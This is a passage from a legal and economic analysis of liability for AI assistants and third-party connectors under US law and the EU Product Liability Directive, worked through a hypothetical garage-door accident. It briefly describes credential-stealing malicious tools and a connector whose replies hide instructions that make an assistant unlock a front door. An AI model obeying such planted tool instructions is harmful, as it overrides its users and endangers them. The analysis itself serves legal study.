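In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied this rule to a language model. Character.AI is an app for talking to chatbots that play characters. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, became deeply attached to one of them and died by suicide in February 2024. She sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The founders had worked on language models at Google before starting the company. Garcia alleged that the model behind the app was first built at Google, and that Google had contributed technology to the app and supplied the computing power it needed. Google answered that the app contained none of Google's parts.

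When the court ruled in May 2025, it had no evidence before it, so it had to take Garcia's allegations as true and decide whether they amounted to a valid claim. It held that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia had alleged that Google contributed technology directly and was closely involved in putting it to use, and the court found that sufficient. She alleged that the defect was the model's human-like manner, which had led the boy to attach too much meaning to its words.

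The court interpreted substantial participation broadly. It relied heavily on the fact that Google supplied cloud services, although it also cited a case in which a firm that co-designed car seats with the car's manufacturer had not participated enough. Renting out computers, even specialised ones, looks like less involvement in a product's design than that. In *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability*, Sayidali draws the practical lesson that suppliers could insist on safety tests or content filters before letting another firm build their model into a consumer product.

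No court decided whether the allegations were true. After the ruling, a Google spokesperson told Law360 that the company had not created, designed or managed "any component part" of the app. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle Garcia's lawsuit and those of several other families. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reports that the terms were not public and that the court filings contained no admission of liability. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

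Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI entered bankruptcy in October 2026 and put itself up for sale under a court's supervision. Anyone with a new claim over the app has an obvious reason to look to a solvent supplier such as Google. In the garage case, by contrast, the firm that assembled the product is the rich one. The connector's own code was faulty, so its supplier is liable as the maker of a defective part, but that supplier has hardly any money.

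The component rule could matter more to an assistant maker when another firm builds a home assistant on its model. A maker that rents out a general model is much like the seller of screws. If its engineers helped adapt the model to operate doors, it would face a greater risk of liability under *Garcia*. Publishing a common standard such as MCP resembles making technology public, which the court did not regard as supplying a part.

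### Is software a product?

McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) explain in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* that for decades American courts treated software as a service and left disputes about it to contract law. The Restatement (Third) defines a product as tangible personal property sold for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, also count if they are distributed and used in a similar enough way. Courts generally exclude ideas, words and images, so a book that gives bad advice is usually not a defective product, though one that falls apart is.

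The court in *Garcia* divided the app along these lines, treating it as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. A Florida trial court had reasoned similarly in 2022, when a person hit by a Lyft driver blamed the company's ride-hailing app for distracting the driver. Other courts have refused to treat apps as products. A California judge held in 2023 that Facebook was more like a service, though that ruling did not address its recommendation algorithms.

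The best-known recent verdict doesn't establish that software makers are liable without fault. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube in a case brought by a young woman who said their platforms had addicted her as a child. The law firm Epstein Becker Green calls this a watershed because the jury applied product liability logic to algorithms. But McWaters and Stubblefield point out that the jury found the companies negligent in designing and operating their platforms. McWaters and Stubblefield also cite a 2023 ruling in California's coordinated social media litigation that the platforms were not products, although negligence claims could proceed.

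The judge has since refused to overturn the $6 million award, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. The next such trial in Los Angeles might have clarified the law, but it ended during jury selection in November when Snap settled with two plaintiffs (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). California has also grouped lawsuits against OpenAI under the title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", but that title doesn't determine whether ChatGPT is a product. In an Illinois case, an insurer instead treats ChatGPT as a provider of services and accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence.

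Some scholars want courts to stop asking whether software is tangible and to place liability on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Sayidali replies that judges seem unwilling to skip the question. The law firm Epstein Becker Green expects them to keep answering it feature by feature.

On that approach, the garage door is an easier case than a chatbot. The software moved a heavy door that hit the neighbour, so her claim, like the one about Lyft's app, concerns what the software did rather than anything the assistant wrote. The maker would stress that the connector runs on a remote server and that nobody received a copy of it. If the connector had reported an open door as closed, the harm would have come from information, and product law would probably not apply.

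### The stolen money and the lost recordings

Strict product liability covers physical harm to people and property. As the California Court of Appeal notes, it doesn't cover a product's disappointing value, repair costs or lost profits unless there is also an injury or damage to other property. In *Seely v. White Motor Co.* (1965), a year after *Vandermark*, Traynor explained that a manufacturer can fairly be expected to make its goods safe for everyone, but how well they serve a particular buyer's business depends on what the buyer paid for and what the seller promised. A pedestrian has no chance to negotiate over a truck's brakes, but a haulier who needs a truck that never breaks down can pay extra for a guarantee.

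This reasoning suits the price of a truck better than the family's 3,000 euros. The family lost that money because thieves exploited a defect in the product, not because the product was disappointing. They also had no real chance to negotiate over how the supplier stored their card details. Even so, the loss is purely economic, and most courts would probably leave the family to rely on their contract with the assistant maker, so any terms limiting liability would matter a great deal.

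The recordings might count as other property if the court accepts that data can be property. The maker would argue that they were part of the product that failed because the connector stored them.

### What Washington proposes

The Trump administration wants courts to settle most questions of liability for harm caused by AI. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, prefer existing liability law to new rules. Legal experts doubt that existing law is enough, partly because it is unclear whether the firm that built a model or the business that used it should pay. Law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an AI agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, and no one would be liable. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces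 Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also described liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question, and that OpenAI faces a lawsuit over attacks by its agents.

Existing state product and negligence law covers outside tools. It is fairly clear about parts that a manufacturer builds in, but states disagree about marketplaces and courts about software.

Several bills would change part of this, though none appears to have passed by early December 2026. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in autumn 2025, would settle the threshold question by classifying AI systems as products. Victims would still sometimes have to prove carelessness, because the bill makes developers liable for failing to take reasonable care, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), which argues that the bill would set American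 AI back.

A summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee adds that a *deployer*, roughly a firm that uses a developer's AI system, could stand in for the developer and be liable to the same extent. Contract terms between the two that unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable. The relationship between an assistant maker and its suppliers is similar, but the code that opens a garage door may contain no AI, and its supplier might therefore be neither a developer nor a deployer under the bill.

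Newer proposals focus on what the models themselves do. A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would hold developers liable unless they had taken reasonable steps to limit their models' ability to hack. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make developers liable for harm even if they took reasonable care, Stanciuc reports. Senator Cynthia Lummis has instead proposed protecting AI developers from liability when licensed professionals use their products, according to PYMNTS.

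The AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) is the bill that comes closest to addressing third-party tools. It would let people appoint an AI agent to act for them on large online platforms, which could not simply exclude other firms' agents or favour their own. According to a summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), an agent with access to email or credit cards would also have to behave in a "fiduciary-like manner", somewhat like a trustee. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user. The proposals, as these summaries describe them, also leave open who pays when an assistant follows its instructions correctly and another firm's connector causes the damage.

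## The European Product Liability Directive: components the manufacturer consented to

American courts still disagree about whether software is a product. In the European Union, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats it as one if it reaches the market after 8 December 2026. The directive makes manufacturers liable for defective software without proof of carelessness, and for some components that other firms connect to it. The neighbour's claim against the assistant maker therefore depends mostly on whether the maker consented to the connector.

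The Directive replaces one from 1985 that owed a good deal to Justice Traynor. According to Wagner (2024), *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, Hans-Claudius Taschner, who led the original project at the European Commission, adopted Traynor's argument that a manufacturer can insure against accidents and spread the cost over all its customers. Wagner finds a different principle in the new Directive, that "liability follows control". The driver controls an ordinary car, but the manufacturer determines how a self-driving car behaves and so should bear the cost of accidents. A firm that can change its software after selling it keeps control in a similar way.

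### Assistants already on sale

The European Parliament's summary of the Directive gives a starting date one day later, after 9 December. The 1985 Directive still applies to products that reached the market before 9 December, so under that wording neither directive would have covered a product launched on 9 December. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap.

The starting date causes a bigger problem for assistants. A product is placed on the market when someone first supplies it in the EU, and many of today's assistants have been available there for years. They may therefore fall under the 1985 Directive, and lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product under that directive.

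A large enough update can bring an older assistant under the new rules. This follows from the recitals, explanatory paragraphs that courts use to interpret the articles but that cannot override them. Recital 40 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as newly supplied when an update substantially modifies it. Unless product safety rules set another threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. Giving a text-only assistant control of doors could qualify, but a bug fix would not. The rest of this section assumes that the family got both the assistant and the connector in 2027.

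### How a connector becomes part of the assistant

For the maker to be liable for the connector, five things have to be true:

1. **The assistant is a product.** Article 4(1) includes software, and recital 13 adds that it doesn't matter whether the software runs on the user's device or in the cloud.
2. **The assistant maker is its manufacturer.** A firm that sells an agent under its own brand is a manufacturer too, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out, even if another firm built it.
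3. **The connector is a component.** Components include any tangible or intangible item that is part of the product or connected with it. They also include *related services*, digital services without which the product could not perform one of its functions.
4. **The connection is within the manufacturer's control.** Under Article 4(5), this is the case if the manufacturer makes the connection itself, or "authorises or consents to" another firm's connecting or supplying the component.
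5. **The connector is defective and causes the damage.** Article 8(1) then extends the manufacturer's liability to that damage.

The supplier is liable as well, and according to the law firm Freshfields, the victim can sue either firm directly.

Scholars disagree about how far this reaches when no physical device is involved. Wagner concludes that the Directive covers even a service connected only to other software. A connector attached to an assistant is such a service. Izquierdo Grau (2026), in *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning*, argues that programs and AI systems must be part of a machine or device, and doubts that the Directive covers a chatbot offered as an online service. Wagner's reading fits the text better, because recital 13 expressly includes software supplied as a service and software sold on its own.

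The assistant can also be a component of another product. One of the related services listed in recital 17 is a voice assistant that lets people control other products. If the garage door opener's manufacturer presented the assistant as part of its product, the manufacturer could be liable for the assistant's mistakes. The neighbour might then have another solvent defendant, although in her case the assistant sent the right command.

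### Authorising a connector or merely allowing it

Manufacturer's control will probably cause the most disputes, because assistant makers handle connectors in many different ways. Recital 18 gives two examples of consent. A manufacturer of smart home appliances consents if it agrees to let another firm supply updates for them. A manufacturer also consents if it presents a component supplied by someone else as part of its own product. But a manufacturer does not consent "merely by providing for the technical possibility" of a connection, by recommending certain brands or by not prohibiting a component.

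Under the Commission's 2022 proposal, which EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* reproduces, a manufacturer controlled a related service if it supplied the service, recommended it or otherwise influenced its supply. A maker whose assistant suggested a connector during a conversation would probably have been liable for it. The final text allows the maker to defend itself by describing the suggestion as a mere recommendation.

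Recital 50 contains the most useful example for assistants. A manufacturer presents a smart television as including a video app, but the buyer has to download the app from another firm's website. The manufacturer is still liable for defects in the app because it presented the app as part of the television. An assistant maker that advertises garage control and then sends customers to its directory for the necessary connector is in much the same position. The comparison is weaker if the maker advertises a general assistant and users choose among dozens of connectors with different purposes.

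A directory of reviewed connectors is harder to classify. The maker has examined each connector, approved it and kept the power to remove it, which in ordinary language sounds like authorising it. The maker's best answer is that listing a connector permits nothing new, because users of assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT can connect an unlisted tool by typing in its address. A maker whose assistant accepts only approved connectors can't make that argument. Under the consent test, a maker that vets every tool may therefore be more exposed to liability than one that vets none.

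The maker's consent also has to cover the update that injured the neighbour, because Article 4(5) mentions updates along with components. If the directory's terms let suppliers change their connectors whenever they like, the maker has arguably consented to changes it never saw. If the terms require a new review, the maker can argue that it consented only to the version it tested. A court may not find that persuasive if the assistant kept calling the connector after the update.

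Article 4(5) also counts a manufacturer's ability to supply updates as control. Recital 19 suggests that this means the assistant itself stays within the maker's control for as long as the maker can update it. A broader reading, in which being able to update the assistant also gives the maker control over its connectors, would make consent almost irrelevant. Every maker can update its assistant, so every maker would be liable for any connector that anyone attached, and the limits in recital 18 would have no purpose.

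### Defences that fail

In California, the maker's best reply to the neighbour was that an update introduced the defect long after the family got the assistant. Article 11(1) of the Directive provides a similar defence for defects that probably did not exist when the product reached the market. But Article 11(2) removes that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a related service within the manufacturer's control, or if the manufacturer failed to supply an update necessary for safety.

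Wagner reads this last rule as an implied duty to provide safety updates, although under recital 51 the Directive creates no such duty. A customer could not use the Directive to demand an update, but a manufacturer that doesn't provide one may be liable for the resulting damage.

Other defences fail too:

- **Another person's act.** Under Article 13(1), a third party's conduct does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also contributed to the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of someone who exploits a security flaw. If burglars used a flaw in the connector to wipe the family's recordings, the maker could not reduce its share by blaming the burglars. The victim's own fault can still reduce the compensation, for example if the victim carelessly failed to install an update.
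- **Contract terms.** Article 15 prevents manufacturers from limiting or excluding their liability to the injured person. A statement that a review "isn't a security audit" therefore cannot remove liability, though it may help show that the maker did not present the connector as part of its own product.
- **Ignorance of the defect.** A manufacturer escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. What the manufacturer itself knew is irrelevant. A single test would have revealed that the garage door moved the wrong way.

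The Directive also makes it easier for the neighbour to prove her case. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as its log of tool calls. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction, such as a glass bottle exploding, the example in recital 46. A door opening when someone tells it to close probably counts too. The maker can try to disprove these presumptions.

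### Small suppliers and free software

Article 12(1) makes the two firms jointly and severally liable, so the maker may have to pay the neighbour in full and then try to recover money from the supplier under national law.

Under Article 12(2), the maker cannot bring such a claim against a small software firm if it waived that right in their contract. The firm must have been a small enterprise when it put the component on the market. Under the EU's definition, that means fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than 10 million euros, counting any linked firms. The neighbour can still sue the supplier despite the waiver. Recital 54 justifies the rule by the need for innovation and the fact that the manufacturer of the whole product is liable anyway.

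In the garage case, a waiver would cost the maker little because the supplier has hardly any money. It would cost more if a small supplier had insurance, because the maker would give up its claim to the insurance money.

A component's supplier has a separate defence if the product's design or its manufacturer's instructions caused the defect. MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* describes how an AI company could use this defence when a carmaker builds its model into a car. The company could also blame a substantial modification by the carmaker, but it would have to prove that the modification was outside its control, which is difficult while it still supplies updates. The connector's supplier has no such defence, because its own update moved the door the wrong way.

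Many connectors are free software, which anyone may use, copy and change. The Directive does not apply to free software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. But under recital 15, a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects. As Wagner puts it, the exemption protects private developers rather than a type of software. If a volunteer had written the connector and the maker had built it in, the neighbour could sue the maker under the Directive, but not the volunteer. If the family had found the volunteer's connector on its own, the neighbour might have nobody to sue under the Directive.

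A free connector can still count as commercial. Under Recital 14, software supplied in exchange for users' personal data is commercial if the supplier uses that data for more than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

### A defect in the assistant itself

An assistant's maker is not liable for a defective connector it did not consent to, but it is always liable for a defective assistant. Article 7(2)(d) requires a court assessing a product's safety to consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it. Recital 32 gives smart home systems as an example. After the malicious tools of 2025 and 2026, an assistant maker can hardly call bad connectors unforeseeable.

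The clearest case would be a connector whose replies contain hidden instructions to unlock the front door. If the assistant follows them and a burglar injures someone, the victim can argue that a safe assistant would not follow instructions from a connector. That argument would not depend on whether the maker consented to the connector.

The garage accident is less clear, because the assistant sent the correct command. The neighbour would need to describe a safer design. If the door was already shut, an assistant that checked the door's position first would have had no reason to send a command. That check takes almost no effort, though it relies on the same untested connector to report the position correctly. She could also argue that the assistant should not operate heavy doors right after an update, but many users would find that annoying.

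Wagner's analysis suggests that this claim is less strict than it looks. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from the manufacturer's own specification, however careful the manufacturer was. A door command that does the opposite of its description resembles such a defect. But Wagner argues that a court can find a design defect only by weighing the risks a better design would have avoided against the costs of that design, much as it would in a negligence case. The neighbour's claim over the connector would therefore be easier to prove than her claim over the assistant's design.

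A warning would not fully protect the maker. Under Recital 31, a warning is not enough to remedy an otherwise defective product, because the test is the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. The box that ChatGPT users tick before adding an outside connector may still influence what the public can expect from such connectors.

### Information, leaked data and money

Article 6 covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of private data. Recital 24 excludes pure economic loss and breaches of privacy unless they result from one of these kinds of damage.

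The Directive doesn't cover most of the harm from postmark-mcp and the ClawHub skills, which mainly stole emails, passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Recital 20 distinguishes the destruction of data from leaks, so victims would get no compensation for the theft alone. They could have a claim if the same tool had erased their family photographs.

Information is not a product either. Wagner cites a 2021 decision in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper containing wrong medical advice was not a defective product. By the same reasoning, Wagner would exclude an app that gives wrong advice about edible mushrooms. Izquierdo Grau has similar doubts about a chatbot that gives medical advice to a user with a fever. Most errors that an assistant picks up from a search engine probably count as information too, at least when they cause harm because a person believes them.

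But data that a machine acts on can be part of a product. Recital 17 counts the traffic data in a navigation system as a related service. If the connector falsely reported to the parent that the garage was empty and the parent locked someone in, the harm would come from information. If the assistant instead relied on that report to close the door itself and the door hit someone, the victim could argue that the software's action caused the injury.

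### The garage door under the Directive

The table shows when the assistant maker would have to pay under the Directive.

| How the connector arrived | Broken wrist | Lost recordings | Stolen 3,000 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker built it in | yes | yes, but the sum may be small | no |
| The user picked it from the reviewed directory | if the maker consented | if the maker consented | no |
| The user typed in its address | only if the assistant itself was defective | only if the assistant itself was defective | no |

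**If the maker built the connector in**, the neighbour has a very strong claim. The late update is no defence, and neither the maker's careful review nor the supplier's lack of money reduces what the maker owes her. She can recover her medical costs and lost income, and compensation for pain as far as national law allows.

The family can claim for the recordings because Article 6 lists private data separately, which avoids the American dispute about whether data are property. But Wagner expects this rule to have little practical effect. If a backup exists, the family has lost nothing, and if the recordings are gone for good, the loss is mostly sentimental. Wagner places sentimental losses outside the Directive, although Article 6(2) lets national law compensate them. The family could still claim the cost of hiring a data recovery firm. It would get nothing for the recordings if a parent also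 used them for work, because the Directive excludes data used even partly for professional purposes.

**If the user picked the connector from the directory**, the result depends on how the maker presented it. A court would have good reason to treat the listing as a recommendation if it named the supplier, the family accepted the supplier's terms, and the family could have added the same connector by hand. The neighbour has a stronger case if the maker advertised garage control as a feature of the assistant or allowed only approved connectors.

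The neighbour has a weaker alternative if the maker did not consent. Article 8(4) can make an online marketplace liable like a distributor if an average consumer would believe that the marketplace, or a trader under its authority, provides the product. The marketplace avoids this liability if it names a liable firm in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. If the connector's supplier is a registered European company, the maker can name it, leaving the neighbour to sue a company that can't pay. The rule would be more useful against a directory full of anonymous sellers, such as ClawHub in January 2026, if users could conclude contracts with traders there.

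**If the user typed in the address**, the maker only made the connection technically possible. The neighbour can sue the supplier, whose software is itself a product, but to succeed against the maker she must prove a defect in the assistant. Article 8(5) allows, but does not require, member states to compensate victims when the liable firm is insolvent.

In the fourth route, another firm's agent used the connector. The maker may have consented to the agent but not to every connector it called, and the Directive has no specific rule for such chains.

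The family cannot recover the 3,000 euros under the Directive by any route. It could instead bring a contract claim or use the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which the Directive leaves untouched. Article 82 of that regulation lets people claim compensation for financial loss caused by a breach of its rules. If the maker decided why and how the built-in connector stored card details, and the lack of security broke those rules, the maker would have to prove that it was in no way responsible for the leak to avoid liability. If the family added the connector by hand, the supplier is the more likely defendant.

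### Duties to check components in advance

Two other EU laws require precautions before an accident happens. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software that can connect to other devices or networks. Its Article 13(5) requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence when they build in other firms' components, so that the components do not compromise the product's cybersecurity. This duty also covers free software that nobody supplies commercially. The duty applies from 11 December 2027, although manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026. An assistant installed as an app would normally come under the Act, but one used only through a website may not.

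This duty fits the leaked card details much better than the broken wrist. Storing card details where thieves can find them is a cybersecurity failure, while a door that moves the wrong way because of a programming mistake is mainly a safety failure. Under Article 10(2) of the Directive, a court presumes a product is defective only if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. In Wagner's example, a car's violation of emission limits does not make it defective for the purposes of a traffic accident. A breach of the cybersecurity rules would therefore help the neighbour's claim less than it would help the family show carelessness in a claim under national law.

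Article 25(4) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system and the firms that supply its tools, services or components to have a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers that publish tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they supply general-purpose AI models.

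A household assistant is probably not high-risk just because it can close a garage door. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that an agent's legal treatment depends on what it does, in which field and to whom. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, so its provider would need an agreement with the firm that supplies a CV-screening tool. A customer service agent that answers questions and processes refunds usually is not high-risk. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start by listing all of the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems. This list would also help a court find out which connectors a maker knew about.

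Lawmakers have postponed these high-risk rules through the AI omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. Nannini and colleagues note that by early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents or their use of tools.

### National laws and the dispute in Parliament

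Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Germany's parliament voted on its bill on 8 October, according to the Bundestag's *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, and the new law takes effect on 9 December. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) calls it the first comprehensive revision of German product liability law since 1989 and predicts that the courts will have to work out when a software error leads to compensation.

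The deadline matters to victims because a directive does not by itself create claims between private parties. If a country misses the deadline, the neighbour cannot sue the maker directly under the Directive, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible. Once countries have complied, their rules should be very similar, since Article 3 generally forbids stricter or more lenient ones. They can still differ on compensation for pain and may remove the defence for undiscoverable defects.

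The Commission had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for cases where the victim must prove fault. Wagner explains that it would have given victims access to evidence and created presumptions about fault and causation, but no new grounds for claims. He saw no urgent need for it. The Commission formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025 because it expected no agreement, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026).

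A year later, some politicians wanted to revive the withdrawn AI liability proposal. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed the Italian Social Democrat Brando Benifei about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the firms behind an AI system. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the parties supporting Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over the question in the European Parliament on 22 October 2026, with Socialists and Greens calling for a new AI liability act. The Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. She wants a new act to cover the testing and development of AI as well.

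The centre-right Swedish member Arba Kokalari, who led Parliament's work on the omnibus, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules. But those rules mainly cover what firms must do to make AI safe, not whether they owe a victim compensation. Van Sparrentak's comparison also leaves out the fact that the new Directive already treats defective AI much like a defective charger when it injures someone.

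A revived AI Liability Directive would be most useful for losses that the product rules exclude, such as the family's 3,000 euros. But if it covered only harm from AI systems, it might not apply to a connector that contains no AI, which is also a gap in the AI LEAD Act proposed in the United States.

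## What each rule does to the incentive to vet

Under the EU's consent test, a maker that reviews connectors may have to pay for more accidents than one that doesn't. Whether makers would respond by reviewing less depends on what a review costs, how much harm it prevents and who pays for the remaining harm.

### A thousand connectors

In this invented example, an assistant maker offers 1,000 connectors, of which 50 (5%) are hazardous. Each hazardous connector causes 200,000 euros of harm unless it is removed, or 10 million in all. A basic review costs 2,000 euros per connector and catches 60% of the hazardous ones. A deep review costs 10,000 euros per connector and catches 90%. The maker removes every hazardous connector it catches in time to prevent the harm.

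| Review | Cost of reviewing | Hazards missed | Remaining harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 10 million | 10 million |
| Basic | 2 million | 20 | 4 million | 6 million |
| Deep | 10 million | 5 | 1 million | 11 million |

Basic review costs society the least. Reviewing everything deeply instead would prevent another 3 million euros of harm but cost another 8 million, which makes it worse than reviewing nothing.

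Combining deep and basic review does slightly better than basic review alone. Suppose 100 of the connectors operate doors or move money, and 20 of the 50 hazards are among them. If the maker reviews those 100 deeply and gives the other 900 a basic review, it spends 2.8 million euros and misses 14 hazards. The total cost, including harm from the missed hazards, is 5.6 million euros.

The result depends on the 5% hazard rate. Basic review is worth its cost only if more than about one connector in 60 is hazardous. Malicious tools are rarer than that in the larger samples, so malice alone would not justify spending 2,000 euros on each connector. Careless flaws are much more common, though most would do far less than 200,000 euros of harm.

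### What the maker chooses under four rules

Suppose the maker cares only about its own costs, and each supplier has 20,000 euros and loses all of it if it is liable for harm its connector causes.

**No liability.** If nobody has to pay, the maker reviews nothing and the victims bear the full 10 million.

**Negligent selection.** A court would probably regard the basic review as reasonable care, since it prevents 6 million euros of harm for 2 million. A maker that skipped it would owe the 6 million, so it pays for the review. It then owes nothing for the 20 hazards the review missed. If a court mistakenly demanded deep review, the maker would still do only the basic review and pay 3 million for the harm that only a deep review would have prevented, because this would cost it 5 million in total instead of 10 million.

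Under **strict liability**, the maker pays for all the remaining harm, so its costs are the totals in the table above. It chooses basic review because that has the lowest total, 6 million.

**Supplier-only liability.** The maker reviews nothing. The 50 suppliers pay 1 million between them, and the victims bear 9 million.

| Rule | Review | Maker pays | Suppliers pay | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
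| No liability | none | 0 | 0 | 10 million |
| Negligent selection | basic | 2 million | 0.4 million | 3.6 million |
| Strict liability | basic | 5.6 million | 0.4 million | 0 |
| Supplier-only liability | none | 0 | 1 million | 9 million |

Negligent selection and strict liability lead to the same amount of review here, but only if courts know what a basic review can catch. Strict liability also rewards a maker for using a better method that no court requires yet. If the maker found a way to catch ten more hazards for 500,000 euros, it would save 2 million euros under strict liability but would only lose the 500,000 under negligent selection.

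### When reviewing counts as consent

Suppose the maker is strictly liable for the connectors it reviews and lists, but not for those users add by typing in an address. The EU Directive could work roughly this way if courts treated every reviewed listing as consent.

A maker with a reviewed directory would pay 6 million euros, or 5.6 million after recovering what it can from suppliers. If it closed the directory and let users add the same 1,000 connectors by hand, it would pay nothing. The maker therefore does best financially by not vetting the connectors, and the victims bear 9 million euros, the same as if only the suppliers were liable.

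This assumes that the maker loses no business by closing its directory and that users still add the same connectors. Neither is very likely. The maker might also keep reviewing for three other reasons.

The first is reputation. Suppose customers leave whenever a connector causes harm. With no liability, basic review pays for itself once each harmful connector costs the maker about 67,000 euros in lost profit, because 2 million euros of reviewing prevents 30 of them. Under the consent rule, reviewing also brings 4 million euros of liability, so the lost profit has to be three times as high, at 200,000 euros per connector (leaving aside any money from suppliers). Reputation may still be enough to justify review, but it gives the maker more reason to prevent accidents that make the news than password thefts that nobody traces to a connector.

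Insurance does less to encourage vetting. An insurer could charge a lower premium to a maker that reviews its connectors, but a maker that isn't liable for connectors added by hand has no liability for them to insure. A home insurer has more reason to care, and could charge a household more for using unreviewed connectors if it knew about them.

The third reason is that a court may find the open design itself unsafe. If the maker had to pay for more than 60% of the harm from manually added connectors, open connection would cost it more than the 6 million euros it pays with a reviewed directory. Even a smaller share would give it a reason to make open connection safer, for instance by asking for confirmation before dangerous actions or restricting what a new connector can do. If such features cost 1 million euros and prevented 40% of the harm, the total cost of the features and the remaining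 harm would be 7 million, which is worse than with basic review but much better than with no precautions.

### Suppliers with little to lose

Economists call a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay everything it owes, even if it can pay part. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that someone with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 just like one of $30,000, because they cannot lose more than they have.

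In the connector example, a supplier that doesn't know whether its product is hazardous faces a 5% chance of causing 200,000 euros of harm. The expected harm is 10,000 euros, but the supplier expects to pay only 1,000, which is 5% of its 20,000. A basic review costs 2,000 euros and would reduce the expected harm by 6,000, but it would reduce the supplier's expected payment by only 600, so the supplier doesn't do one.

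Shavell separates this lack of care from a second problem, that judgment-proof parties take up too many risky activities. A supplier that expects to earn 3,000 euros from its connector will publish it, even though the expected harm is more than three times as large.

In Shavell's model, the first problem is less severe under a negligence rule, because a careful party escapes liability completely instead of just making an accident less likely. In the connector example, a supplier that would be liable under this rule for any accident after skipping the review would pay for the review if it had more than 40,000 euros. Under strict liability, it would need about 67,000. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* disputes this ranking and finds more care under strict liability when precautions cost money and not just effort. Reviews cost money in the connector example, but negligence still gives the stronger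 incentive there, so the ranking seems to depend on the details of the model. A supplier with 20,000 euros skips the review under either rule.

### Making the principal pay

One of Shavell's remedies is to extend liability to someone who has money and can influence the injurer. Sykes (1984), in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability*, found that whether this makes economic sense depends heavily on whether the agent can pay and whether the principal can observe the agent's precautions. In *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, a survey of this research, Kraakman (1998) wrote that the choice of rule has little effect if the principal and agent can both pay and can bargain at little cost, because they can divide the cost of liability by contract.

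The supplier's lack of money is therefore a reason to make the assistant maker liable. But the maker can only partly observe the supplier's care, since it can test the connector but can't see the code behind it. Kraakman reports Sykes's warning that holding principals liable when they can't monitor their agents may even reduce safety, because the agents then expect to pay less themselves. This risk is small when suppliers could pay only 20,000 euros anyway. Even a maker that can't monitor its suppliers would have a reason to offer fewer dangerous connectors if it had to pay for the harm they cause.

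In *Beyond Master-Servant*, Arlen and MacLeod (2005) criticise the law for treating employees and independent contractors differently. A firm can reduce its liability by giving up control, even where control would be a cheap way to prevent accidents. It also has a reason to hire contractors who couldn't pay damages. The consent rule gives an assistant maker much the same reasons not to review third-party tools.

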